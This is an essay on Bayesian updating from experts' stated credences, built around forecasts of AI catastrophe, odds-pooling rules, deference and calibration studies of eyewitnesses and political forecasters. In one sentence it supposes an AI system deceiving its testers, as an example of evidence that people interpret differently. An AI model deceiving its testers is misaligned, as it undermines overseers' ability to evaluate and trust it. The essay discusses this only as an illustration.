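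John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how people could reach agreement by taking turns to state their credences. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9, and the claim is that it is 3 or 4. The number is 1. Ann learns only which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the number, and Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, is in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows how the other's numbers are grouped.

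1. Ann knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she says "one third". She would have said the same for 4–6, so Bob learns nothing new.
2. Bob knows that it is between 1 and 4, so he says "one half". This tells Ann that it isn't 5 or 6.
3. Ann says "one third" again. If she had started with 4–6, she would now be certain that it was 4, so Bob can rule out 4.
4. Bob is left with 1, 2 and 3, and says "one third".

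Ann's second "one third" is more informative than her first because it shows that Bob's opinion gave her no reason to change her estimate. Yudkowsky's certainty could, in principle, be informative in the same way. If he stays near 99% after hearing that Christiano is at 20%, he might have evidence that outweighs whatever Christiano knows. But his staying there suggests this only if he would have moved had his evidence been weaker.

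Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that people can agree on a credence that their combined evidence doesn't support. Suppose Ann sees one coin toss, Bob sees another, and they consider the claim that the coins match. Each has a credence of one half, and telling each other so will never change it. If they told each other what they saw, they would know whether the coins match.

Something similar could happen with AI. One researcher might know that a training method produces dangerous goals above a certain scale, and another that a company is about to exceed that scale. Each could reasonably report a moderate risk, and they would only discover that the risk is high by exchanging reasons. A reader who collects experts' probabilities but ignores their arguments can underestimate the risk in a case like this, and overestimate it in others.

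Yudkowsky and Christiano have exchanged opinions and reasons for years and still disagree, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions doesn't hold for them. They may have started with different priors, or one may not be updating as he should, or may think the other isn't. Unshared evidence can't be the whole explanation, since ideal reasoners with a common prior would have taken into account that the other had evidence they hadn't seen.

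### Why the authors are so sure

The quotation from Yudkowsky comes from *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms's reply to a review of the book by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident. Harms says the blogger misunderstands what they are arguing, which is that their thesis is true, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it.

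Harms goes further and says that a non-expert who finishes the book about as pessimistic as its authors "is making an error". Its authors are pessimistic because they spent many years looking for solutions and found none, whereas the book is a short introduction for the public. Harms thinks no book by one author should make people confident of a controversial claim they can't immediately check. By the same rule, a reader of one hopeful book shouldn't come away as sure as LeCun.

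This is sensible advice, but it means the book isn't the full argument. Arthur could ignore Ernie's credentials because Ernie had given him everything. If Yudkowsky and Soares left out much of what convinced them, the book can't screen off their confidence, and their confidence is some evidence about what they left out. Harms calls it an ad hominem to criticise the thesis because its authors are too confident. But he gives some weight to other people's opinions himself when he tells Bentham's Bulldog that he is much more optimistic than people he respects and should be closer to the philosopher Toby Ord, who is at about 10%.

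One commenter on Harms's essay, who had complained in a separate review that the book doesn't argue for its thesis, agrees that the book shouldn't raise readers' confidence in that thesis above 90%. But the commenter objects that the authors never explain why their own confidence is higher. They could have warned readers in the introduction that they had studied the question for decades and could give only the basic considerations. They would then have been asking readers to treat them as database experts.

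Other readers had similar complaints. *Review of If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* makes three criticisms, the first of which is that the book lacks an argument for its thesis. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED* finds the case "maybe plausible" without a sudden jump in AI abilities, but can't see the argument that it is certain. The Argument's reviewer has been arguing with Yudkowsky directly for years and agrees with about half of what the authors say, but thinks the book proves less than it states. If Yudkowsky had decisive evidence that didn't fit into a short book, we would expect people who have argued with him for that long to have come closer to his view.

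Harms and another commenter disagree about whether an unconvincing book is evidence against its thesis. The commenter thinks it is, because a leading expert would collect the best arguments available. Harms replies that a lack of proof is a fact about the list of arguments, and is a reason to disbelieve the claim only if the claim predicts that we would have found good evidence by now.

They could settle much of this with a likelihood ratio. A reader might expect such authors to write a convincing book half of the time when their thesis is true and a fifth of the time when it is false. An unconvincing book then has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.6, which lowers a 10% probability that the thesis is true to 6.5%. If an introductory book would probably fail to convince either way, the ratio is close to 1 and Harms is right. But according to the first arrow in Yudkowsky's chain, true claims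 tend to have better arguments, so when someone's best argument is poor, that must count against the claim to some extent.

The critic who wanted an explanation also asks why the failed search for solutions should lead to 99% confidence in disaster. Many capable researchers know of no alignment proposal they expect to work, yet are far less certain of disaster. The critic once asked Yudkowsky about this at a conference, and he gave an answer about rockets that the critic didn't consider an explanation.

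A defender of Yudkowsky answers that these other researchers place substantial hope in unknown unknowns, and that uncertainty doesn't justify expecting a good outcome, just as not knowing the winning lottery numbers doesn't give someone an even chance of winning. The critic thinks the real mistake is to put the estimate at 99% because you have considered many proposals and none seems to work, and suspects this may be a major crux between Yudkowsky and people with much lower estimates.

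If that is the crux, the authors' extra confidence comes mainly from a judgment about how much hope to place in solutions nobody has thought of, rather than from hidden facts. The lottery comparison helps the defender only if good outcomes are rare among the possibilities we can't foresee, as winning tickets are in a lottery. We know how many tickets a lottery has, but not how many ways alignment research could succeed.

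Yudkowsky has tried to say what others are missing. He told Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, that any consistent and reasonable story about the underlying mechanisms will lead to a less optimistic forecast than people get by freely combining the features they would like. He worried that perhaps only a rare kind of life experience could teach this. Shah replied that he didn't understand why this would be true of every reasonable story. If the insight is real and Yudkowsky can't put it fully into words, readers can learn something from his confidence that they can't learn from his arguments. But a mistaken intuition would be just as hard to put into words, so readers need evidence from outside the argument to tell which he has.

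## How far a stated probability should move a reader

Take a reader who thinks there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence, if somebody builds one, would kill everyone. She has read none of the arguments. She then hears that a well-known author puts the chance at 99%, and she learns nothing else about his views. Her odds are 1 to 9, and by Bayes' theorem she should multiply them by a likelihood ratio:

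odds after = 1/9 × P(he says 99% | claim true) ÷ P(he says 99% | claim false)

The formula uses the 99% only as a statement the author might or might not have made. If he would have made it whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1 and she stays at 10%. If he says such things eleven times as often about true claims as about false ones, she moves to 55%. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of statistical work on the problem, recommends this approach, which treats the expert's opinion as data. Someone who thinks the expert is highly incompetent will end up with roughly the probability they started with.

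The ratio is hard to find. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, accept Bayes' theorem as the correct standard but look for a shortcut because they doubt that people can apply it directly. Suppose you care about two claims and know two other people, who state their credences in multiples of 10%. To be ready for anything they might say, you would need opinions about more than 300,000 combinations. And if you have just met a professor from the other side of the world, you can't already have a view about how often she says 70% when she is right.

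### Multiplying the odds

Their rule, which they call upco and others call multiplicative pooling, is to multiply the two people's odds:

combined odds = reader's odds × author's odds

If the reader's odds are 1 to 9 and the author's are 99 to 1, multiplying them gives 99 to 9, or about 92%. If p and q are the two credences, the combined probability is pq ÷ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

The rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem if the reader believes two things about the author:

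P(he says q | claim true) is proportional to q

P(he says q | claim false) is proportional to 1 − q

Easwaran and colleagues illustrate this with someone who rounds his credences to the nearest tenth. If the claim is true, he has a 9 in 55 chance of saying 90% and a 1 in 55 chance of saying 10%. If it is false, the two chances swap. His saying "90%" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9, which equals the odds he stated. The ratio is also 9 for a cautious person who nearly always says something close to 50%, provided that, among claims that start at even odds, the ones he puts at 90% are true nine times as often as they are false.

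A reader who takes an author's stated 99% at face value assumes that he gives that number 99 times as often when such a claim is true as when it is false. That is a lot to assume about somebody she knows only by reputation.

Many people would average the two credences instead, which gives 54.5%, but the result of repeated averaging can depend on the order. Someone at 30% who averages first with a person at 50% and then with a person at 80% ends up at 60%. If she meets them in the other order, she ends up at 52.5%, though she has learned the same things. Multiplying gives her 63% in both cases. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, argue from this kind of consideration that a person at 40% who reads a columnist at 80% should multiply, which gives 73%, rather than average, which gives 60%.

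An average also can't be higher than the highest opinion that goes into it, and sometimes the right answer is higher. In another of the philosopher David Christensen's examples, a doctor is 97% confident of a drug dose, and an equally good colleague independently reaches the same dose with 96% confidence. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident because her colleague agreed with her. If they multiply their odds instead, both reach 99.9%. Each was allowing for a possible mistake, and it is very unlikely that both made mistakes that led to the same dose.

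Suppose two people watch 100 close races between horses A and B, and each horse wins 50. Each person correctly identifies the winner 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both will say "A" in about 32 of the races A wins and about 2 of the races it loses. When they agree on A, they are therefore right in about 32 of 34 races, or 94%, although neither was more than 80% sure.

Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy. In the AI case, a sympathetic reader who already thinks disaster 60% likely and hears "99%" would move to 99.3%, which makes her surer than the author. That is reasonable if her 60% rests on things the author didn't know. If she got to 60% by reading his earlier essays, she is counting his reasons twice.

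The simple rule fails in a different way for less confident authors. In 2023, Christiano estimated a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI. Suppose the reader's 10% is for the same outcome. Multiplying her odds (1 to 9) by his (1 to 4) gives 1 to 36, which would lower her estimate to 2.7%, even though he has studied the matter and thinks the outcome twice as likely as she does. This happens because the rule treats 50% as neutral and any lower number as evidence against the claim.

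Fifty per cent is the wrong neutral point for some claims. Easwaran and colleagues imagine that you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you it is either 8 or 9 April, with 50% on each. If you apply the rule to "8 April or not", you stay at 1 in 365 for 8 April, as if she had told you nothing. If you apply it to all 365 days at once, you reach 50% for each of the two dates, which is right. Alice's 50% is informative because someone with no information would have said 1 in 365.

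### Dividing out where the author started

Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, an article in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, explain what the reader should look for. She wants the benefit of the author's evidence, and his current credence is a mixture of that evidence and whatever he believed before he had it. The evidence shows up in how far he moved. If she knows where he started, she can divide it out:

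combined odds = reader's odds × (author's odds now ÷ author's odds at the start)

Suppose the author already thought disaster 90% likely before he looked into it. His evidence then raised his odds from 9:1 to 99:1, a factor of 11. The same factor raises the reader's odds from 1:9 to 11:9, or 55%. If she multiplied her odds by his final odds instead, she would get 92%.

| Author's credence at the start | Author's credence now | Likelihood ratio | Reader moves from 10% to |
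|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 891 | 99% |
| 50% | 99% | 99 | 92% |
| 90% | 99% | 11 | 55% |
| 99% | 99% | 1 | 10% |

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that a person's credence, in log-odds, is their starting point plus the strength of their evidence. An author who was always at 99% therefore gives the reader no reason to move. If an author began at 90% and is now at 99%, they already had 3.2 of their 6.6 units (in base-2 log-odds) before any evidence came in.

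The correction can also increase an author's influence. If Christiano had started from the reader's own 10%, his 20% would have a likelihood ratio of 2.25 and would raise her to 20%, whereas multiplying by his odds alone would lower her to 2.7%. Dan Hendrycks went from about 20% to more than 80% in two years. His odds rose by a factor of at least 16, which would take the reader to at least 64%, whereas multiplying by the odds of 80% alone would take her only to 31%. Someone who was fairly relaxed about AI and became alarmed gives her more evidence than someone who was always equally alarmed. But Hendrycks changed his mind between 2021 and 2023, when much of the news about AI was public. If the reader's 10% already takes that news into account, she can't count all of his shift.

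We often don't know what an author believed at first, though people do say things like "I used to think X, but over time I've come to think Y". Pettigrew and Weisberg observe that people often describe such a shift because the experience behind it is too hard to put into words. Yudkowsky suggests that some rare kind of life experience might be needed to see why hopeful stories about AI fail. If he can't convey the insight, he could still report what he believed before he had it and how much it changed his view.

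When the starting point is unknown, multiplying the two people's odds as they stand is equivalent to merging their starting points and then adding the evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg think a reader should sometimes want this. They imagine two people with no data on a new kind of event, one of whom has thought about it and expects its chance to be low. His opinion might be the same as if he had started with no view and seen the event fail to happen once. If his reasoning deserves that much respect, the other person can treat it as an observation.

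It matters why an author was at 90% before he looked closely. If he had reasoned well about what very capable machines tend to do, the reader has grounds to keep that part of his confidence and go to 92%. If he is gloomy by temperament, she should divide out that starting confidence and go to 55%. If she can't tell which, she should settle somewhere in between.

The same division corrects for a known bias. A basketball fan might expect a fellow fan to give their team at least a 60% chance of winning tonight, whatever its prospects. Easwaran and colleagues suggest making 60% the neutral point, so that only a higher figure counts in the team's favour. If an author would say 90% about the dangers of any new technology, 90% is his neutral point, and his 99% again has a ratio of 11. They also allow for an anti-expert, a pundit so reliably wrong that his confidence is a reason to doubt the claim.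 If he said 99%, a reader who started at 10% would divide by his odds of 99 to 1 instead of multiplying, and fall to about 0.1%. Being that reliably wrong is hard, and overconfidence alone doesn't make someone an anti-expert.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive a different correction for people who exaggerate. If someone overstates his log-odds by a known factor, the reader divides them by that factor. If an author who started from even odds doubles his log-odds and says 99%, his evidence favors the claim by about 10 to 1. That evidence moves a reader who started at 10% to 53%.

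### What has to be independent of what

Dividing out the starting point is exactly right only under certain conditions. Let A be the claim, E the reader's evidence and F the author's. Pettigrew and Weisberg need the two bodies of evidence to be independent once we suppose that the claim is true, and again once we suppose that it is false:

P(E and F | A) = P(E | A) × P(F | A), and the same for not-A

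They also need the reader and the author to agree on how probable the author's evidence is in each case:

reader's P(F | A) = author's P(F | A), and the same for not-A

Tammet and colleagues state similar assumptions for their version, in which both people start from the same credence. They assume that each person is well calibrated and that the two people's evidence is independent given either outcome. If the shared starting credence isn't 50%, multiplying the two people's odds counts the starting odds twice, so Tammet and colleagues divide by the starting odds once.

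The same stated probability should move you further if it rests on evidence independent of yours. Suppose you have seen a poll and are 70% confident that most voters favour a party, and you meet a rational person who is 80% confident. If she saw your poll plus some others, you should join her at 80%. If she saw entirely different polls, Pettigrew and Weisberg say that you should go above 80%. If you both started at even odds, multiplying your current odds by hers would take you to about 90%.

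Our reader has read nothing about AI risk, so she and the author share little evidence. The requirement that they agree about what the evidence means is harder to meet. Suppose an AI system deceives its testers. The author may think this is four times as likely in a world where superintelligence would kill everyone as in one where it wouldn't, while the reader thinks it equally likely in both. They agree on the facts, but if she multiplies her odds by the same factor he did, she adopts his interpretation along with his evidence. She can do that if she thinks he is better at interpreting such results, but not merely because he has seen more of them.

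The mathematics was also built for hypotheses about chances, such as the bias of a coin, and it can give the wrong answer for a single outcome. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people draw a coin from an urn that contains fair coins and coins that land heads two-thirds of the time. Each has separate evidence about which kind they drew, and each is 60% confident of heads. Multiplying their odds gives 69%, which is higher than any coin's chance of heads. They should instead pool their opinions about the kind of coin and calculate the chance of heads from that, which gives about 62%.

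Something like this could be true of AI. Perhaps people's evidence is about how difficult alignment is, and even if it is very difficult, disaster would be only 90% likely, since developers might get lucky. In that case, two people who each put the chance of disaster at 80% shouldn't raise each other's estimates to 94%.

### Doubt about the speaker

So far the reader has trusted the author to use "99%" as a careful person would. She might instead think he is probably careful but not be sure. How much difference can that small doubt make?

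In this example with made-up numbers, an author is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable author says 99% in half of the cases where the claim is true, and 1/99 as often when it is false. An unreliable author says 99% whether or not the claim is true. The reader thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the author they are reading is reliable.

P(he says 99% | true) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55

P(he says 99% | false) = 0.9 × 0.5/99 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.105

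The likelihood ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.105, or about 5.3, which raises the reader's probability from 10% to 37%. If she were certain that the author was reliable, the ratio would be 99 and her probability would rise to 92%. If she thought there was a 50% chance that he was reliable, the ratio would be 1.5 and her probability would rise to 14%.

Nearly all of the 0.105 comes from the unreliable author. Reliable authors hardly ever say 99% about a false claim, so when somebody does, he is almost always unreliable. This is also why the author can't overcome the reader's doubt by being more emphatic. If he says 99.9%, and a reliable author would say that 1/999 as often about false claims as about true ones, the ratio rises only from 5.3 to 5.5. It can't go higher however certain he claims to be, because the unreliable author alone contributes 0.1 to the denominator.

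The table shows where a reader who starts at 10% ends up. For each statement, a reliable author's number can be taken at face value, and an unreliable author would have made the same statement regardless.

| Probability that the author is reliable | He says 90% | He says 99% | He says 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 92% | 99.1% |
| 0.99 | 46% | 79% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 37% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 14% | 14% |

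Only a reader with no doubts about the author should care much about the difference between 99% and 99.9%. For a reader who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the author is unreliable, even the difference between 90% and 99% is fairly small.

The statement also changes how reliable she thinks the author is. Before he spoke, she was 90% sure that he was reliable. But she thought the claim unlikely, and a reliable author would say 99% about such a claim only about 5% of the time, whereas the unreliable one always would. She should now be just 33% sure that he is reliable. The same calculation leaves her more worried about AI and much less trusting of the author.

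These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that an unreliable author always says 99%. If he says it half of the time, the ratio for a reader with a one in ten doubt is 9.2 and she reaches about 50%. If he says it one time in ten, she reaches 78%. So an author's certainty should move a reader more on subjects where people rarely express certainty without good reason. Human extinction doesn't seem to be such a subject, because many people have been sure of it before. Readers are also more likely to hear of an author who is certain than of one who has written a cautious book, so unfounded certainty looks more common among the authors they hear of than it is among people who have studied the question.

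The same doubt limits how far an optimist should move a reader. Suppose an author puts the chance of disaster below 0.01%, the figure one newsletter gives for LeCun, and the reader is again 90% sure that he is reliable. Taken at face value, his number would lower her estimate from 10% to about one in 90,000. But with a one in ten chance that he would have said it anyway, her estimate falls only to 2%.

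Forensic science has the same problem. Experts give courts a likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence, and someone else has to decide how much weight to give it. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations of Forensic Expert Opinions* (2024) treats each expert's ratio as evidence for a recipient called Alice. In an example with two experts, when Alice has no data on their performance, their opinions persuade her less than the evidence itself persuaded either expert. She can then revise how much weight she gives their ratios by learning from tests in which the right answer is known, but no such tests exist for superintelligence.

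### After reading the arguments

When an author says he is 99% certain of a claim, some of his reasons are in his book. A reader who has read the book has already weighed those reasons for herself, so if she also gives the 99% full weight, she counts them twice.

Easwaran and colleagues deal with shared knowledge by moving the neutral point again. In Southern California it is sunny about 80% of the time. If a friend there says that Saturday has an 80% chance of sun, he adds nothing to what everybody knows, and only a different figure would suggest that he had seen a forecast. Likewise, the reader and the author both know the published arguments, so the author's 99% is informative only to the extent that it differs from the probability he would give if those arguments were all he had.

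Suppose an author states a probability of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, and the arguments alone would bring him to 97.5%, or 39 to 1. The rest of his evidence is then worth a factor of 99 ÷ 39, or about 2.5. Suppose also that the reader is at 10% after reading the arguments and trusts her own judgment of them.

| How she treats his 99% | Ratio before reading | Result | Ratio after reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
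| At face value, author began at 50% | 99 | 92% | 2.5 | 22% |
| At face value, author began at 90% | 11 | 55% | 2.5 | 22% |
| Reliable with probability 0.9 | 5.3 | 37% | 2.0 | 18% |
| Reliable with probability 0.5 | 1.5 | 14% | 1.3 | 12% |

Every figure shrinks, and the largest shrink most. It no longer matters whether the author began at 50% or 90%, because the reader is dividing by where the arguments would have left him, which already reflects his starting point. If the arguments had contained all of the author's evidence, the ratio would be 1 in every row, which is Yudkowsky's case of an argument that screens off authority.

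The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much evidence the author left out, which may be a lot if the book is only a short introduction, as Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares's is. If the published case alone would take such an author only to 90%, the unpublished evidence multiplies the odds by 11. A reader who trusts the author completely would then go from 10% to 55%, and one with a one in ten doubt would go to 30%. But an author who appeals to this much unpublished evidence asks for more trust than one who has laid out the case.

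Reading can also change the reader's opinion of the author. If he is careful about his sources and fair to his critics, she may go from 50% to 90% sure that he is reliable, and the ratio after reading would be 2.0 instead of 1.3, which is higher than the 1.5 she gave his bare assertion. The opposite happens if she finds that he ignores obvious objections.

Even when a reader and an author have exactly the same evidence and still disagree, the author's opinion can be worth something to the reader if their mistakes are independent. When two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, they start from the same total, and agreement between them is excellent evidence that the arithmetic is right. Agreement has a more limited effect in an example from Easwaran and colleagues, in which two meteorologists study the same data, which supports a chance of rain of either 60% or 40%. Each is 75% sure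 that it supports 60%, and so is 55% confident of rain. Their agreement should make them 90% sure of that reading, which raises their confidence in rain to 58%. Agreement can't raise it above 60%, because the data doesn't support a higher chance than that, however well they read it.

The arguments about superintelligence are probably closer to the weather data than to the bill. An author's certainty could convince a reader that he has understood the arguments correctly, but she might still think that such arguments can't support 99% confidence in a claim about something nobody has ever built.

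### Adopting the author's number outright

Sometimes a reader should adopt an expert's credence outright. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who pool everything they know and agree on a credence, say 10%. One then investigates while the other learns nothing new. If the investigator returns with a credence of 99%, the other person should move to 99% too, because the investigator started from their shared estimate, has all of the other person's evidence and more, and the other person has no doubts about how the investigator used the new evidence.

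This is the top row of the table of starting points, where the likelihood ratio is 891. In the illustration with reliable and unreliable authors, the reader could reach that ratio only if the author claimed complete certainty. She would also have to put the chance that he was unreliable below about 1 in 1,800, which few readers could do for any author.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) ask what deferring to somebody should mean in general. Under the standard principle, Reflection, you adopt the person's opinions as your own once you learn them, which is the rule already given for a database expert.

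They show that it fails for an expert who is modest, meaning he isn't certain that his own opinions are the ones that deserve deference. Suppose you want to defer to whoever is best informed about AI risk, and that person is only 70% sure that he is the best informed. If you learn that he is, you will be certain of it and he won't, so you can't match all of his opinions.

A popular repair is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if he also learned that he was the expert. Dorst and colleagues object that this test can count people who are always wrong as experts. For example, a supposed expert might always give only 20% to whichever of two possibilities is true. You would do better by giving each 50%. Yet he passes the repaired test because, once he learned which opinions the expert has, he would know which possibility is true and correct his own opinions.

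They propose that you defer to someone if you would rather let them make any decision for you, using their credences, than make it with your own. They compare this to giving the person power of attorney. They prove that it is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust, which for a single claim comes to this:

P(claim | the expert's credence is at least t) ≥ t

If you learn that the expert is at least 99% confident of something, you should be at least 99% confident of it too. You may even become more confident than the expert. For example, you might be undecided between two possibilities but know that the expert will give the first a probability of 90% if the first is true, and the second a probability of 80% if the second is true. If you then hear that the expert gives the first 90%, you can be certain that it is true. Dorst and colleagues show that the proposal also amounts to expecting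 the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

The reader with a one in ten doubt fails this test. Consider a drastic precaution that is worth taking only if the chance of disaster is above 90%. The author puts the chance at 99%, so he would take it. She knows that when he says 99%, her own estimate will be 37%, so she would not want him to make that choice for her. She might let him decide about a less drastic precaution that is worth taking above 20%, since they would make the same choice. A reader can therefore support most of what an author recommends even when her credence is far below his.

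Deference can be limited to a subject. You can let a weather forecaster decide whether you take an umbrella and still decide for yourself whether last week's bananas are fit to eat. Dorst and colleagues apply their test to a single question by considering only the decisions whose results depend on the answer. To adopt an author's 99% probability that superintelligence would kill everyone, a reader would have to let him make every decision whose result depends on whether it would, including those that make sense only for somebody who is nearly certain.

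## How often very confident people are right

A reader deciding how far to trust an author who is 99% sure can check how often other equally confident people were right. Psychologists have measured this for eyewitnesses, political experts and volunteers in forecasting tournaments. People who say they are nearly certain are right 97% of the time in some settings but only about 75% of the time in others.

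### Scoring a forecaster

To measure a person's calibration, researchers group the person's forecasts by stated probability and calculate what share of each group came true. They plot the results as a calibration curve, which is a straight diagonal line if the person is perfectly calibrated. If someone's 90% forecasts come true only 75% of the time, the curve falls below the diagonal at that point, and the person is overconfident.

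It takes many forecasts to check whether someone is well calibrated at very high confidence. Someone who says 99% but is right 95% of the time still has a 36% chance of getting twenty such forecasts in a row right. Over a hundred forecasts, they would miss about five, while a well-calibrated person would miss about one.

Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) describes a weather forecaster who works where half of all days are wet and always puts the chance of rain at 50%. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but not useful. A useful forecaster also needs resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't.

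Scoring rules reward both qualities with a single number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* uses the example of a forecaster who gave Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, a 60% chance of staying in power until the end of 2016. The score is 0.16 if he stayed and 0.36 if he fell. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.)

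The logarithmic score looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

| Stated probability | Brier, if right | Brier, if wrong | Logarithmic, if right | Logarithmic, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.014 | 6.6 |
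| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.0014 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

A forecaster who said 99% and was wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for someone who said 90%. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for the same mistake is twice as large at 99% as at 90%, and it is infinite at 100%, so later correct forecasts cannot bring the average back down.

Under either rule, forecasters do best on average by saying what they believe. If someone whose forecasts come true 90% of the time says 99% instead of 90%, their average Brier score worsens only from 0.090 to 0.098, while their logarithmic score worsens from 0.47 to 0.68. Saying 99% would score better than saying 90% only if they were right more than 94.5% of the time under the Brier score, or 96% under the logarithmic one.

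### Weather forecasters and eyewitnesses

Researchers usually treat weather forecasters as the model of good calibration. Moore and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, in which meteorologists forecasting the next day's rain or snow had an average Brier score of 0.13. These forecasters answer much the same question every day and learn the answer a day later.

Eyewitnesses have a far worse reputation. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions since 1989, and that mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to over 70% of them. American courts responded by giving less weight to witnesses' certainty. Georgia's supreme court advised judges to stop telling jurors that they may consider how certain a witness is, and New Jersey's standard instructions describe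 confidence as "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

Wixted and Wells think courts have overcorrected. They look at cases where police test a witness properly. The witness sees photographs of one suspect and at least five "fillers", people known to be innocent who look similar enough that the suspect doesn't stand out. The officer in charge doesn't influence the choice, and the witness immediately says how sure they are, before anyone can tell them whether they chose the suspect.

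Researchers reanalysed experiments in which volunteers watched a staged crime and then tried to pick out the culprit. In the fifteen experiments that measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, witnesses who picked the suspect with a confidence of 0 to 20 were right 63.7% of the time. Those with a confidence of 90 to 100 were right 97.1% of the time overall, and at least 94% of the time in each experiment.

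Unusually, these results give a likelihood ratio for stated confidence. Half of the lineups contained the culprit, so the odds that the suspect was guilty were even before the witness chose. A highly confident choice raised the odds to about 33 to 1, while a hesitant one raised them only to about 1.8 to 1. Courts had missed this partly because they relied on the correlation between confidence and accuracy. That correlation averaged only 0.37 in three older experiments that Wixted and Wells reanalysed, even though accuracy in the same data rose from 61% at the lowest confidence to 97% at the highest.

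The 97% figure measures how likely an identified suspect is to be guilty, which is what a court needs to know. It leaves out witnesses who picked a filler, since the police already know that those witnesses are wrong. If those mistakes are counted, witnesses in one of the fifteen experiments who were 90% to 100% sure were right about 85% of the time. A figure like that is a better guide to how often a very confident speaker is right.

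Confidence is much less informative when the lineup is unfair. In one experiment, the culprit had a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. When the suspect was the only person in the lineup with that feature, highly confident witnesses were right about 66% of the time, compared with 86% when everyone had it or had that part of the face covered. The witnesses had no way of knowing that the lineup had misled them, so they could be sincerely confident in a wrong identification.

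Confidence can also grow after the first test for reasons unrelated to memory. In 1985 Jennifer Thompson told a court she was certain that Ronald Cotton had raped her. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. When she first saw his photograph, she had hesitated for nearly five minutes and said, "I think this is the guy." She became sure after the police confirmed her choice. Wixted and Wells note that in most cases where DNA evidence cleared someone an eyewitness had misidentified, the witness had low confidence at first and high confidence at the trial. When an author has defended a view in public for years, among people who agree with it, the author's confidence is more like Thompson's at the trial than like her confidence when she first saw the photograph.

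Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, compared an online experiment with 6,230 participants to 348 real lineups by the Houston police. Nobody knows for certain which Houston suspects were guilty, so they estimated accuracy with a statistical model. Assuming that half of the suspects were guilty, highly confident identifications were about 97% accurate in both sets of data. The model suggested that only 35% of the Houston suspects were guilty. At that rate, the ratio of 33 from the earlier experiments would make a confident identification about 95% likely to be right.

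In the online experiment, participants saw the culprit from a simulated distance of between 10 and 210 feet. At 10 feet, 33% of them identified a suspect with high confidence. At 210 feet, fewer than 3% did, but those who did were right 89% of the time. Most witnesses seem to have known that they hadn't had a good look, and reported lower confidence. Wixted and Mickes also discuss a harder experiment in which only 19 of 1,194 people were highly confident at the longest distance, and 63% of those were right.

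In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) found that high confidence did not predict accuracy. They showed a staged theft in virtual reality headsets to 842 children and 213 adults, who saw the culprits for either 6 or 34 seconds. Memory was weak in every group. Too few adults were highly confident for the researchers to plot the adults' results, so the finding rests mostly on children.

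*Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (2026) looked at real cases in which police showed a witness a single suspect. The more confident the witness, the stronger the other evidence against the suspect tended to be, but only up to the second-highest level of confidence, "probably the person". The other evidence was no stronger when witnesses were at the highest level.

### Political experts and tournament forecasters

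The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of experts' confidence for almost twenty years and reported it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He gave experts three possible outcomes for a political or economic event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. They rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10.

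According to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*, he collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts. About 15% of the events they said had little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of the "sure things" did not. The experts had more than twelve years of experience on average. Epstein (2019), in *The Peculiar Blindness Of Experts*, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, writes that experience, specialty and access to secret information made no difference to their accuracy.

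The scale had only eleven steps, so an expert who was 96% sure may well have rounded up to 10, but rounding can't explain why more than a quarter of the outcomes rated certain didn't happen.

Moore and colleagues report that Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. Expertise raised their confidence more than their accuracy. They were overconfident by over 20 points when forecasting long-term outcomes in their own fields, and by about 3 points when forecasting short-term outcomes outside their fields.

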